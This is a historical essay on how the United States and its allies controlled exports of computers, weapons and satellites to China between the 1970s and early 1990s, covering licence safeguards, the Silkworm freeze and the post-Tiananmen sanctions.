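The board that refused the Burroughs B-7700 computer in September 1975 considered it too sophisticated for China. Gong shows that its range of uses was another reason for the refusal. The Chinese buyer could have used it for hydraulic engineering, metallurgy and much else, so American officials wanted strict safeguards at the site, which China would not accept.

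Broad uses troubled the reviewers because a licence that allowed almost any civilian calculation made military work hard to detect. An inspector who found the machine calculating the properties of a metal could not readily tell whether the metal was for a bridge or a missile.

The Cyber 172 was about as sophisticated as the B-7700, but it was meant only for processing seismic data from offshore oil exploration. A French geophysics company and the French subsidiary of Control Data Corporation, an American computer maker, offered it to China in February 1974, along with the software for this work. Control Data's Canadian subsidiary was trying to sell China the same product. After six months of talks the French group won a $6.7 million contract, and in May 1975 it applied for an American licence through Control Data's head office.

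Washington put the application on hold instead of refusing it. The National Security Council asked the CIA to study China's computer industry. That October, the agency reported that Chinese machines were "only as effective as US computers of ten years ago". The finding could support approval, because China needed the computer badly enough to bargain over it, or refusal, because a military without good computers of its own stood to gain a lot from one.

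The CIA also reported that China refused safeguards such as on-site inspections. The Chinese trading company would not say who would use imported computers or for what. American officials replied that sellers routinely asked for this information, whatever the destination. The State Department eventually dropped the formal end-user statement and accepted a letter from the trading company with "most, if not all, of the pertinent information". It also waived stricter procedures that it required of the Soviet Union. The Ford administration was supposed to be treating the two countries alike, but its paperwork requirements already favoured China.

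Gong writes that the Cyber's narrow use made on-site safeguards unnecessary, but the Commerce Department evidently disagreed. In March 1976 it gave Control Data conditions that were harsher than the company had expected, including limits on official use at the seismic data centre for at least three years after installation. Gong thinks the Chinese would never have agreed to them.

Two months later Control Data got around the problem by proposing a technical service agreement. The company would station one person at the site for eighteen months and possibly make visits afterwards. The Chinese accepted this in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer. A service contract was probably easier to accept than an inspection because buyers of complicated equipment needed foreign technicians anyway. The American firm Geospace had sold China two computers for oil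 surveys by May 1976, and it also arranged for technicians to train Chinese crews on its exploration vehicles.

The Commerce Department approved the Cyber sale on 20 October 1976, and the American delegate in CoCom withdrew his government's objection to the French request. Control Data did not deliver the machine until September 1979, a delay that Gong attributes to complicated administrative procedures. If the technician's eighteen months began on delivery, they ended around March 1981, when the computer presumably had years of use left.

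The narrow use was not the only difference between the two cases. The French government was pressing for the Cyber sale, while no ally backed Burroughs. Mao Zedong had also died the month before the approval, and senior American officials called the sale "a gesture of support to the new Chinese leadership". The safeguards may have made the sale possible without being the reason for it.

### Leases and site visits

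When Deng Xiaoping visited Washington in January 1979, President Carter told him there would be "no problem" with selling an advanced computer if the Secretary of Commerce certified that China would use it only for civilian purposes. Carter also proposed a long-term lease to get around the strict controls on computer exports, and Deng found this acceptable.

By 1987 American firms had leased powerful computers to China for seismic work. A lease has some advantages for the supplier's government, because the company still owns the computer, has a reason to keep track of it, and can refuse to renew the agreement. But the company could hardly remove the machine from China if the Chinese government objected, and ending the lease would not erase the results of calculations already done.

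As relations improved, Washington also became less insistent on a single, narrow use. Under a plan that Chinese officials proposed in January 1979, the East China Institute of Computer Technology acquired two IBM 3032 computers worth $15 million. The institute processed data for major engineering and scientific projects, a range of uses at least as broad as the one that had troubled reviewers of the B-7700. The end-user statement was also less informative for a shared computing centre, because the institute was the named user but other organisations supplied the work. The same problem arises in checks on data centres today.

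Baldrige's Commerce Department memorandum of March 1983 reported that when officials approved goods above the two-times level, they often required monthly or quarterly site visits and other constraints that they seldom imposed on non-communist countries. China had rejected inspections in 1975, so it had either softened its position or found visits easier to accept than permanent supervision.

A visitor could confirm that a computer was still in the right room, but it was much harder to establish what it had been used for since the last visit. The visitor would have needed a reliable log of the programs it had run and enough expertise to recognise any that served a military purpose. American rules for supercomputers later provided for such logs.

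Rules on servicing and spare parts also helped officials stay informed after a sale, and gave Washington some continuing influence because complex machines need parts. According to Lee, the 1983 rules still limited one standing licence for servicing equipment in China to the minimum needed for normal operation. Exporters could now supply parts to repair Chinese aircraft and ships, but they needed documents showing where the repair would take place and what type of craft it was for. These rules would have been least useful for a computer that was reliable or that Chinese engineers had learned to repair.

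The administration sometimes accepted a military use instead of trying to prevent it, as with the HYSHARE 700, which Keyworth had supported despite its value for missile calculations. In *Export License for HYSHARE 700*, Reagan's national security adviser, Clark (1983), told Baldrige on 29 January that issuing the licence was "in our overall national security interest". His one-sentence decision mentions no safeguards, though Commerce may have added some to the licence.

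### China's promise not to re-export

Keeping the goods in China became more important once Washington was willing to accept some Chinese military uses. In August 1979 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told the head of Japan's defence agency that the United States would sell China sensitive technologies, but that China should not transfer them to a third country. By 1983 Washington wanted China to make that commitment in writing.

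Getting re-export assurances from China delayed the new export rules. On 11 October 1983, a trade newsletter cited by Nimmo described the assurances as the "block" to announcing the policy. Even after China's letter arrived in November, the Commerce Department waited for other agencies to clear it before publishing the technical rules later that month.

The assurance mattered more under the new rules, which gave great weight to the risk of diversion to a hostile country. Lee's example is North Korea, which was hostile to the United States but not to China. A promise not to supply Moscow was fairly believable, because China had little reason to strengthen its main military rival, but a promise not to supply North Korea was less so.

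China's foreign trade ministry later issued end-user certificates for individual sales as well. Each certificate identified the Chinese buyer and the intended use, and gave the American government an official body to hold responsible if something went wrong. But the ministry's job was to promote trade, and it was vouching for organisations within its own government.

Even when China fully kept a promise about an American computer, the promise did not necessarily cover a weapon that Chinese engineers had designed with the computer's help. The missiles in the 1987 dispute over China's sales to Iran were Chinese products.

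British officials were sceptical of such promises in general. When a delegation for the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) asked them in early 1990 about East European guarantees not to pass technology to the Soviet Union, they called the guarantees suspect at best and probably worthless. Checks would work only if they confirmed that the goods had reached the right users and continued for as long as the equipment lasted, which the officials thought would cost too much. A Chinese promise not to help Moscow was more credible than one from a Soviet ally such as Poland, but the point about cost applied equally to China, where the Cyber agreement had provided for eighteen months of supervision.

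### Evidence of diversion

The public evidence that China diverted Western goods in the 1980s is thin. Nimmo names no item, route or buyer in connection with the intelligence reports that led Washington to tighten licensing in 1982. The reports may have concerned illegal purchases in the West rather than licensed goods diverted in China. Licence conditions could not prevent such purchases, because smugglers did not apply for licences.

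Some sellers avoided the system. Gong reports that in 1972 French exporters used a Swiss subsidiary to sell China a cine-theodolite, an instrument for tracking missiles, without going through CoCom. Nimmo found that long delays led some small American companies to risk exporting illegally. She cites Chipex, which pleaded guilty in an export case in 1983.

The clearest documented diversion within China happened after the Cold War. In 1994 the American government licensed McDonnell Douglas to send machine tools to China for making airliner parts at a planned centre in Beijing. The following year the company reported that six of them had gone instead to a factory in Nanchang that also did military work. This was about the easiest kind of diversion to detect, because machine tools are large and fixed in place. Military use of a computer at its approved location would have been much harder to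 detect.

The lack of proven cases from the 1980s is weak evidence that diversion was rare, because officials had few people to check thousands of licences and the most worrying misuse was also the hardest to detect. But some machines were more likely to sit unused than to be diverted. The Office of Technology Assessment found that imported computers sometimes stood idle because the Chinese buyer lacked trained staff or enough electricity.

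The line between civilian and military users was also unclear. By 1987, according to the same study, China had told its military industries to help civilian production, partly because defence cuts had left many of their factories with spare capacity. A weapons factory could truthfully certify that it wanted a machine to make consumer goods, and still have the machine available for weapons work if military orders picked up. Similarly, the army would have owned the spectrum analyser that went to an army hospital, even if the hospital used it as promised.

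### Why American re-export rules angered allies

The United States also applied re-export controls to its allies. If a British or French product contained American parts or know-how, the manufacturer could need Washington's permission as well as its own government's before selling it to China. In 1971 the Scottish firm John Brown Engineering wanted to sell China gas turbines that used General Electric components and know-how, so the British government had to ask for an American licence. The Commerce Department promised an answer within two weeks, half the usual time, and that December the firm signed a contract worth £3.5 million.

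That case went smoothly, but the seller still had to wait for a foreign government to approve an export from Britain. Control Data's French subsidiary waited seventeen months for its American licence for the Cyber 172.

The resentment lasted until the end of the Cold War. Nearly all the Europeans the National Academies' delegation met in 1990 thought their own countries controlled exports adequately and saw the American rules as a threat to their sovereignty. French industrialists said they had to comply with two sets of laws, one complicated and available only in English. They also suspected that American firms used the rules to stay ahead of foreign competitors. A group of British manufacturers called the controls "damned interference" and said many firms avoided American partners in case Washington changed its policy.

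Washington had some reason not to rely entirely on its allies. British officials told the same delegation they believed other CoCom members were letting controlled technology leak through re-exports. If an American component could reach China through a less careful ally, strict licensing in Washington would mainly have penalised American exporters.

The CoCom agreement of December 1985 removed part of the problem, but allied companies still needed American permission for re-exports to China above the green line. British officials also opposed a wider system of end-use checks because they expected it to extend American authority over British companies further.

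## What China bought and what its military gained

According to official figures cited by Nimmo, American high-technology trade with China grew from about $350 million in 1982 to an estimated $1 billion in 1983. In 1980 officials approved licences for exports to China worth $374 million, more than 60 per cent of it for equipment to make semiconductors. By 1985 the total was almost fifteen times as large, and most of it was for computers. The table uses figures from the Office of Technology Assessment.

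| Year | All approved licences for China | Computers | Computers' share | Civilian aircraft and helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $2,004 million | $1,164 million | 58% | $164 million |
| 1985 | $5,493 million | $3,897 million | 71% | $1,025 million |
| 1986 | $3,366 million | $2,694 million | 80% | $117 million |

### Why licence values mislead

China received goods worth far less than the value of the licences approved. The licences approved in 1985 were worth $5,493 million, but all American exports to China that year came to $3,855 million, including goods that needed no individual licence.

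The gap between approved and actual exports was widest for computers. In 1985 officials approved almost $3.9 billion of computer exports, while American companies shipped about $187 million worth of computers and office machines. Delay explains only part of the difference. Some goods licensed in 1985 would have shipped in 1986, but the 1985 shipments were also worth less than a fifth of the computer licences approved in 1984.

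OTA concluded that companies often got a licence but never made the sale. Exporters filed duplicate applications, and Chinese buyers might have lost interest during a long review or failed to find the foreign currency. Even used licences overstated the trade. In 1986 exporters returned 2,688 used licences worth $761 million, but had shipped only $483 million of goods under them.

Actual exports from the industries that the controls mainly affected are a better guide. These industries, which made computers, telecommunications equipment, aircraft, precision instruments and advanced manufacturing equipment, accounted for between a quarter and a third of American exports to China in 1985, or roughly $1 billion to $1.3 billion. This was close to the estimate for 1983 and below the $1.5 billion to $2 billion that officials had forecast for 1984, though the categories may not match exactly.

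Sales of the most advanced goods were still rising quickly. Exports of computers and office machines grew by 85 per cent between 1984 and 1985, and exports of telecommunications equipment by 72 per cent. But total American exports to China were lower in 1986 than in 1980, because farm sales fell by more than machinery sales rose. Japan sold China twice as much as the United States did, helped by government aid, export finance and quicker licensing.

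### Arms sales

Weapons went through a separate system. In 1981 Washington took China off the list of countries barred from buying American arms, and the State Department then handled the applications. From 1984 China could also buy through the Foreign Military Sales programme, in which the Pentagon acts as middleman between the buying government and the manufacturer. This gave Washington more control over what China received, which may be why some observers thought the Chinese would rather deal with companies directly.

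Companies submitted 12 applications to sell military goods to China in 1981 and 269 in 1985. In 1985 officials approved about 60 per cent of the military applications, attaching conditions to a third of those approvals, and refused 11.5 per cent. They refused fewer than 1 per cent of applications for dual-use goods. These figures do not support the complaint by some exporters that it was easier to get approval for a weapon than for a microcomputer.

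Four sales attracted public attention:

- In 1984 China bought 24 Sikorsky helicopters, a civilian version of the Black Hawk, for its armed forces.
- In 1985 its navy bought five General Electric turbine engines.
- China also bought technology for making artillery shells. Some observers had expected it to spend $500 million on this, but the final value was about $22 million.
- In 1986 it agreed to buy new electronics for its F-8 fighter, for about $550 million.

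American companies delivered about $28 million of military goods to China under commercial contracts between 1981 and 1985, compared with about $500 million to Taiwan. Neither figure includes government sales.

China bought little partly because its leaders did not want to spend the money. Defence was officially the last of their four priorities for modernisation, and the military's share of national output had fallen sharply since the 1970s. The armed forces were also so large that equipping them with imports would have been too expensive. China preferred to buy the technology and make the weapons itself, and often bought a few examples of a foreign system to study. The United States, however, mostly offered finished equipment for defence against tanks, aircraft and submarines, with little of the technology needed to produce it.

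### The F-8 fighter

The F-8 was a 1960s design suited only to daytime fighting. According to the CIA's *China's New Westernized F-8 Fighter*, China wanted to turn the plane into a modern long-range interceptor because it had no effective deterrent to the increasingly sophisticated Soviet air forces in the Far East. Chinese engineers were developing two versions, one with Western technology and the other with Chinese radar, missiles and engines. The second would have given China a fallback if foreign suppliers withdrew.

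The American package consisted of 55 kits, at about $10 million each, for 50 aircraft. The kits included a new radar, navigation equipment, a computer to process flight data and a display that let the pilot read information while looking ahead. China signed the purchase agreement in October 1986. The CIA noted that China also had a tentative contract for Italian missiles, which still needed CoCom's approval.

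The Pentagon told Congress that the sale would "not affect the basic military balance in the region", in a notification quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Agrees to Sell China Electronics to Update Jets*. The upgrade would have covered little more than 1 per cent of China's more than 4,000 fighters. But most of the others had only cannons and could not fly in all weathers, so the upgraded aircraft would have mattered more than their number suggests. Taiwan had particular reason to worry, because Washington had so far refused to sell it a replacement for its ageing F-5E fighters.

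In August 1987 the US Air Force gave the American manufacturer Grumman a contract reportedly worth $502 million, according to The War Zone's *The U.S. Once Helped China Develop a Modern Jet Fighter*. Work continued even after President Bush suspended arms sales to China in June 1989. But the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that in May 1990 China decided not to go beyond the development phase.

The largest American arms deal with China in the 1980s ended before China had a fleet of upgraded fighters, probably in large part because of cost. The National Interest's *Why America Upgraded Chinese Fighter Jets With F-16 Parts* puts the overruns at about $200 million. Grumman had trouble fitting the radar into the F-8's small nose, and each F-8 that China sent had a different cockpit, so engineers had to design a separate interface for each one. A person involved in the programme described the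 result as "China learning about the American defense industry and its cost overruns".

### The anti-submarine study

Civilian technology could also help the Chinese military, but how much it helped depended on what else the military had. OTA tested this with the contractor's study of anti-submarine warfare, which divided the task into stages. A navy has to detect a submarine, identify it, work out its position and movement, get within range and launch a weapon. It may then have to escape and attack again. Each stage has to work reasonably well, because a good sonar is of little use to a ship that cannot get close enough to fire.

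The contractor considered 38 technologies critical. Companies sold 23 of them, at least in simpler versions. Only the other 15, including the methods that identify a submarine from its sound, were unavailable commercially and therefore easy to control.

A single imported instrument, such as a spectrum analyser, added little to China's ability to hunt submarines. A sonar operator also needs sensors that can pick up faint noise at sea and a record of the sounds that different submarines make, and the navy needs a way to track the submarine and a weapon that can hit it. China was weak in several of these areas. It would also have found an analyser extremely difficult to copy, and American companies were unlikely to provide the designs or manufacturing methods.

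The same reasoning applied to laser gyroscopes, which airliners use for navigation and missiles use for guidance. A few gyroscopes would not have made Chinese missiles much more accurate without better maps and other improvements. Copying them required a special glass that only the United States and Japan produced.

OTA treated supercomputers as an exception because they could help with satellite images, underwater sound and the design of nuclear weapons. But China would also have needed software that the United States would not sell. Chinese scientists could have written useful programs themselves, though OTA expected these to remain less sophisticated than American ones for many years. OTA also thought that technology for aiming missiles or receiving satellite images in real time could have changed China's capabilities more than most other exports.

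OTA argued that a single imported technology could fill a critical gap in a modern Soviet weapon, while China had so many gaps that filling one made little difference. The same computer could therefore be more dangerous in Soviet hands even if both countries wanted to misuse it. This is a stronger defence of treating China more leniently than the general claim that China was weak. But it also meant that each new import would become more useful to China's military as China filled its other gaps, so a limit that was safe in 1987 could become too generous without any change in China's intentions.

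### The Spey engine

The British sale of the Spey jet engine showed how hard it was for China to absorb advanced technology. Britain supplied the know-how as well as the engine, but by 1987 the Chinese factory had still not begun regular production. OTA reported that Chinese aircraft factories lacked the technology and metallurgy to make sophisticated jet engines, and that other plants could not reliably produce metals of the required purity, though it did not identify a single cause for the delay.

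The Spey was a hard test of China's ability to copy what it bought, because an engine factory needs suitable alloys, precise machinery and experienced workers all at once, while a purchased computer could be useful without any of these. Still, the case is good evidence against the fear that China could quickly copy whatever it bought, and OTA found very few examples of successful copying by the Chinese military.

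China eventually manufactured the engine as the WS-9 and used it in its JH-7A fighter-bomber in the 2000s. OTA had been right about what Chinese industry could do in 1987, but the sale did give China a military engine, though it took more than 25 years.

Civilian factories had similar problems. American Motors set up a joint venture in Beijing to build its Cherokee vehicle and hoped to quickly replace imported parts with Chinese ones. Local suppliers could not make enough parts of the required quality. A shortage of foreign currency then made it hard to buy American ones, and the plant closed for two months.

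### Machines and skills

A Chinese institute that bought a computer from IBM got some training in how to use it, but not the ability to make another. Other companies had to share more of their knowledge to win business. General Electric won two large orders for locomotives partly because it was willing to share its knowledge of materials and manufacturing. McDonnell Douglas agreed to build 25 airliners with a company in Shanghai, with American supervision and training for Chinese staff in the United States.

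China sometimes acquired technology without buying anything. American and European companies made two sets of proposals to sell it communications satellites, and the Chinese obtained a good deal of technology from these but ordered no satellites. OTA doubted that this was deliberate, and attributed the lack of a decision to rivalry between government departments and a shortage of foreign currency.

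Universities probably taught China more than any of these companies did. About 17,000 Chinese students and scholars were at American universities in the mid-1980s, half of all those China had sent abroad, and most were studying science or engineering. OTA called this education arguably the most important contribution anyone was making to China's technical capabilities. It also addressed a shortage of trained staff, which had left some of China's computers idle and which more imports could not fix.

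Export licences gave Washington little control over this kind of learning, because it could attach conditions to a computer but not to what a graduate did with an engineering degree twenty years later. To reduce it substantially, the government would have had to restrict visas or research funding, which would have signalled a change in its friendly policy towards China and conflicted with academic freedom.

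The Hoover Institution's *Technology and Research* (2019) takes a much darker view of academic exchange. It describes how Chinese agencies recruit researchers abroad, pay them to share their work and use joint laboratories to obtain technology. This supports OTA's view that people and institutions can transfer more than a shipment of machines does. But one of Hoover's main examples, the Thousand Talents Plan for recruiting foreign-based experts, began only in 2008, so it is weak evidence about the students of the 1980s. Most of those students were presumably doing what the exchange programme intended.

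### How great was the military risk?

In 1987 OTA judged that, even in the worst case, technology sales posed "only moderate direct risk to the United States". It found little evidence that imported dual-use technology had contributed significantly to China's military modernisation. Chinese officials in charge of defence technology reviewed large purchases from abroad, but OTA saw no sign of a Soviet-style campaign to acquire particular technologies for weapons.

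"Direct" risk referred mainly to an attack on the United States, which China had few missiles to carry out and strong reasons to avoid. OTA thought China could more easily threaten American allies in East Asia. It also expected China's many dual-use imports to have a noticeable combined effect on military production by 2000, as factories acquired better workers, managers and quality control. It gave China little chance of catching up with either superpower within 30 years, but did not anticipate the Soviet Union's collapse four years later.

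The best-known later assessment is the Cox Report, which a committee of the House of Representatives published in 1999. It accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs and said that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. A group of scholars led from Stanford University replied that some important facts in the report were wrong and several of its conclusions were unwarranted.

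This dispute has only limited bearing on the preference China was given in the 1980s, because a stolen weapon design did not pass through the licensing system and the disputed help with rockets came in the 1990s. The report's policy chapter, the U.S. House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, also describes how the United States further relaxed its controls from early 1994, including those on computers and semiconductor equipment. By 1999 Chinese weapons designers could probably get much better computers than any Washington had licensed in the 1980s, so it is hard to trace their progress to the earlier sales.

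Historians have not settled the question either. Gong judged that the mainframes approved in 1982 could have helped China develop nuclear weapons. That is a reason to think the sales were risky, but showing that they caused harm would require evidence of what Chinese users calculated. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has called the Western contribution to China's military modernisation under-researched. It also notes that Western countries continued to transfer militarily relevant technology after the arms embargoes of 1989, which makes the effect of the 1980s transfers harder to isolate.

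OTA's short-term judgement therefore looks sound, at least for licensed equipment. China's largest arms purchase failed to produce a fleet, and its industry struggled to reproduce what it bought. The long-term effect was probably greater, because China kept the skills and industrial experience after the imported machines became obsolete. But nobody has shown how much of its later military strength came from the looser controls.

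### What the West got in return

The clearest strategic benefit to the United States was intelligence. OTA wrote in 1987 that China and the United States had found many common interests, "reportedly including sensitive intelligence gathering". China had agreed to host an American intelligence station before the large relaxations of export controls in 1983 and 1985, so it did not agree simply in exchange for them. Continued sales may, however, have helped to keep the arrangement going.

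Washington also obtained some commitments from China on nuclear weapons. While negotiating an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation, China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, accepted safeguards and said publicly that it would not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. OTA cited this as an example of the United States using access to technology as a bargaining tool. It thought such bargains could work in a few important negotiations, preferably in private, but not in thousands of routine licensing decisions.

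The military benefit to the United States is harder to establish. The Soviet Union kept an estimated 370,000 troops on the Chinese border, but the two countries had been at odds long before the American technology sales. Better Chinese equipment could still have raised Soviet costs. If China had improved its anti-submarine forces, for example, Moscow might have had to replace the older submarines patrolling the Chinese coast with quieter ones. Visits between the American and Chinese armed forces helped American officers understand the Chinese military, although some observers thought the United States had given much more than it received.

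The commercial return was smaller than enthusiasts had expected in 1983. Trade between the United States and China exceeded $8 billion by 1987, and some American companies did well, especially those that sold goods without investing in factories. Others accepted losses on early ventures in the hope of profiting later. Foreign investment in China fell by more than 20 per cent in 1986, as companies struggled with high costs, unpredictable officials and the shortage of foreign currency.

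Better access to technology did not persuade China to follow American policy on arms exports. OTA cited an estimate that China had become the world's fourth-largest arms exporter in 1986, and China was reportedly selling weapons to both sides in the Iran-Iraq War.

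## How controls tightened again after 1987 and 1989

China's arms sales to Iran led to the first pause in the loosening of controls. In April 1987 Commerce Secretary Baldrige promised Premier Zhao Ziyang that the United States would again ease controls on more categories of technology by the end of the year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China to feel US squeeze on trade* (1987). Six months later the Reagan administration put further loosening on hold.

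### The Silkworm freeze

The dispute was over the Silkworm, a Chinese anti-ship missile that Iran was using in its war with Iraq. In 1987 the United States put Kuwaiti oil tankers under the American flag to protect them in the Persian Gulf. That October Iran apparently fired Silkworms at two tankers. The attack on one of them, the American-flagged Sea Isle City, injured 18 people, including the American captain.

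On 22 October the administration suspended what the Congressional Research Service describes as the gradual liberalisation of the technology that China could buy. The administration called the suspension a proportional response to the missile sales. Washington stopped raising the technical limits but left in place the access that China already had, so newspapers that called the move a freeze on high-technology sales overstated it.

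Both China and Iran denied the sales. Iran's ambassador in Beijing said his country had captured the missiles from Iraq. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Sanctions Unreasonable, China Says* quoted a complaint by China's official news agency that export controls had "nothing to do with the situation in the gulf area". The agency had a point, since nobody had suggested that China used licensed American computers to build the Silkworm. Washington was using access to technology as a bargaining tool in a separate dispute.

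In November, China assured a visiting American under secretary of state, Michael Armacost, that it would take strict measures to prevent the "diversion" of Silkworms to Iran. That wording let China promise to stop the sales without admitting to them. Later that month, a foreign ministry spokesman still insisted that "China sells no weapons to Iran, including missiles", as the Los Angeles Times' *China Says It Has Stopped Selling Silkworm Missiles* reported. American officials said they had photographs of ships loading weapons in China and unloading them in Iran.

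Secretary of State George Shultz lifted the four-and-a-half-month freeze on 8 March 1988, in a toast at a Chinese embassy banquet. The administration said it was satisfied that China was no longer selling Silkworms to Iran. According to the White House, the Chinese foreign minister had told Reagan that China would support a United Nations arms embargo on Iran if an overwhelming majority of the Security Council wanted one. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention an embargo.

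China's conduct changed very little, if at all. Its promise covered only Silkworms, and China kept supplying other weapons. American officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Indicate OK of Iran Arms Ban* put Chinese arms shipments to Iran at about $600 million in 1987 and $200 million in January 1988, with at least $400 million more agreed for later that year. The Iran Primer's *Iran & China* confirms that the transfers continued after the freeze ended. They fell sharply after the ceasefire of August 1988, probably far more because of Iran's needs than because of American export rules.

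China may have broken even its narrow promise on Silkworms. Mann (1989), in *China Said to Offer More Missiles to Iran*, reported signs that China and Iran had reached a new arms agreement in August or September 1988 that included Silkworms. Several senior American officials said they knew of no such deal, and a Chinese spokesman called the reports "sheer rumor". Officials told Mann that Washington might have to restrict technology exports again if China delivered new missiles.

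### The measures of June 1989

Four months after Mann's article, the Chinese army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, while clearing protesters from the area around Tiananmen Square. President Bush suspended all arms sales and military exchanges on 5 June 1989. On 20 June he suspended high-level contacts between the two governments and said the United States would try to postpone new loans to China from international development banks.

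Over the same period, his administration stopped issuing new government insurance for American investments in China, halted work on the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement, and suspended the licences for three American-made satellites due to launch on Chinese rockets. It also opposed any further loosening of CoCom's guidelines for China.

Bush made exceptions almost immediately. On 7 July the State Department allowed the sale of four Boeing 757 airliners whose navigation systems China could have converted to military use. In October Chinese officers went back to work at the two American sites where engineers were upgrading the F-8 fighter. Despite the ban on high-level contacts, Bush secretly sent his national security adviser and the deputy secretary of state to Beijing in July and sent them again in December.

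The arms ban stayed in place, but in December 1992 the State Department released equipment that China had paid for before June 1989. News reports listed electronics for the F-8, machinery for making munitions, four anti-submarine torpedoes and two radars.

### The sanctions law of February 1990

Many members of Congress thought Bush had been too gentle. Congress wrote most of his measures into law and added some of its own in section 902 of Public Law 101-246, which he signed on 16 February 1990. The section combined quite different restrictions, though people often describe it as a general ban on technology exports to China.

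| Subject | What section 902 required | Effect on China's existing access |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom controls | The president had to seek a halt to further loosening | None |
| Investment insurance and project studies | Two American agencies could not support new activities in China | Suspended two aid programmes |
| Weapons | No licences for goods on the US Munitions List, with an exception for parts designed for civilian products | Took back access granted from 1981 |
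| Police equipment | No licences for crime control or detection equipment | Took back access |
| Satellites | No exports of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets | Took back access |
| Nuclear goods | No licences for nuclear materials and equipment, or for other goods that could help make a nuclear explosive | Mostly kept closed a trade that had never opened |

Only the CoCom clause dealt with the ordinary computers and instruments that made up most of the licensed trade. It directed the president to negotiate a suspension of "any liberalization" for China. One example of liberalization it gave was bulk licences, which presumably would have let a company make many shipments under a single approval. The other was raising the performance level below which an exporter needed no permission, which in practice meant moving the green line.

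Congress also required the president to oppose a higher green line, but only for six months, until 16 August 1990. American opposition alone could block the change. After August he still had to seek a joint suspension, but he no longer had to vote against a higher line if the negotiations failed.

Congress considered withdrawing the preference itself. In a non-binding part of the same law, it advised the president to consult CoCom's members about "the current favorable treatment accorded to high technology exports" if repression in China deepened. The favourable treatment was therefore still in force eight months after the killings, and Congress was willing to leave it in place for the time being.

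The president could end any of these restrictions by reporting either that China had made progress on political reform, including lifting martial law and releasing political prisoners, or that ending the restriction was in the national interest. For the nuclear restrictions, he also had to certify that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service, in its later review of the sanctions, called "national interest" the easiest standard to meet in laws of this kind. Bush and his successors used it to exempt individual satellites and to lift the restriction on loosening export controls entirely.

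### China's place in Group V

China almost certainly stayed in Group V after Tiananmen. The Congressional Research Service lists each of China's earlier moves between groups, but none between November 1983 and the 1996 rewrite of the regulations. In March 1994, the Commerce Department created a new general licence for "Country Groups QWY and the People's Republic of China". It would not have needed to name China separately if it had moved the country back to Group Y.

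China also kept the green line. The U.S. House Select Committee found that after Tiananmen, CoCom's members approved no further relaxations meant only for China, but it did not report that they withdrew any they had already approved. In 1992, British officials described the green line as a current benefit to China.

A Chinese factory that wanted a mid-range American computer in 1990 therefore faced much the same formal rules as in early 1989. Officials may have been less friendly, however. Applications above the green line still depended on case-by-case judgement and Defense Department review, so Washington could have refused more of them without changing the regulations. China's existing preferential treatment remained in place but was frozen, so it would lose value only as technology advanced.

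### Europe and Japan

In Madrid on 27 June 1989, the European Community's leaders called for an embargo on arms trade with China, an end to military cooperation and a suspension of ministerial contacts. Their declaration did not define "arms" or mention dual-use goods, and each government applied it under its own law. Dui Hua, an American human rights group, wrote more than twenty years later that European manufacturers would probably not sell China much advanced military equipment even if the embargo ended.

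Japan had little to suspend in this area because it did not export arms. Its main sanction was to hold back 810 billion yen in new government loans, which it began to release the following year.

The Europeans and the Japanese both kept the preference for China in CoCom. When the National Academies delegation visited London in early 1990, British officials acknowledged that they were still, in effect, treating China better than the Soviet Union and its allies. They said they would have to review this once CoCom had agreed on a new control list.

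### Satellites on Chinese rockets

The gaps in the renewed controls were most visible in the satellite trade. Under American law, sending a satellite to China for launch counted as exporting it, even if it belonged to a customer elsewhere and would soon be in orbit. Bush stopped three such exports in June 1989. Two of the satellites were for the Australian operator Aussat and one was for AsiaSat, a company based in Hong Kong.

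On 21 November 1989 Congress barred the government from approving such launches unless the president certified political progress in China or invoked the national interest. Bush invoked the national interest four weeks later and cleared all three satellites, which were worth about $300 million to American firms. The same day, he signed a law restricting Export-Import Bank support for trade with China and immediately waived the restriction.

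Section 902 suspended satellite exports again in February 1990, with the same provision for a presidential waiver. In April 1991 Bush used the waiver for Aussat and Freja, a Swedish research satellite. But he refused to let American companies supply components for a Chinese communications satellite, the Dong Fang Hong 3, because of concerns about proliferation.

In May 1991, after reports of Chinese missile exports, the White House announced that it would issue no more satellite waivers and would refuse China high-speed computers that it could use to test missiles. In June the State Department found that two Chinese companies had taken part in missile proliferation and barred them from receiving missile-related American technology. The United States had accused Chinese state companies of supplying Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile.

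This second crackdown followed much the same course as the Silkworm freeze. On 1 February 1992 China promised in writing to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries, and in March Bush waived the sanctions. In August 1993 the United States again found that China had shipped M-11 equipment to Pakistan and imposed new sanctions. It waived them in November 1994 after another Chinese pledge. In June 1996 new intelligence reports suggested that Pakistan had working M-11 missiles.

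Computer export policy softened too. In December 1992 the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed selling China a Cray supercomputer, which they said had military applications, but the government eventually licensed the sale.

By 1999 the U.S. House Select Committee had counted 13 presidential determinations under the Tiananmen sanctions that allowed American satellites to be launched on Chinese rockets. The bigger risk was probably that American engineers had to work with the people who built the rockets, since a rocket that can put a satellite in orbit has much in common with a long-range missile. The satellites themselves were less of a concern because China was not buying them. The waivers also gave China's launch industry foreign customers and income less than a year after the Tiananmen killings.

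In 1998 Congress tried to restrict satellite waivers by requiring the president to justify each one in detail, but it left the president the power to grant them. It also moved the licensing of commercial satellites back to the State Department, after presidents had transferred it to the Commerce Department in 1992 and 1996.

### The preference loses its purpose

The West had favoured China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, but that strategic case was disappearing even before Tiananmen. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, visited Beijing in May 1989 and ended the long quarrel between the two countries. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe that autumn, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved.

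British manufacturers told the National Academies' delegation in 1990 that Eastern Europe could no longer be considered more threatening than China. They had asked their government to give the Soviet Union and its allies the same treatment as China. A French official had raised a similar objection in 1983, when American officials could still answer that the Soviet Union was the main enemy.

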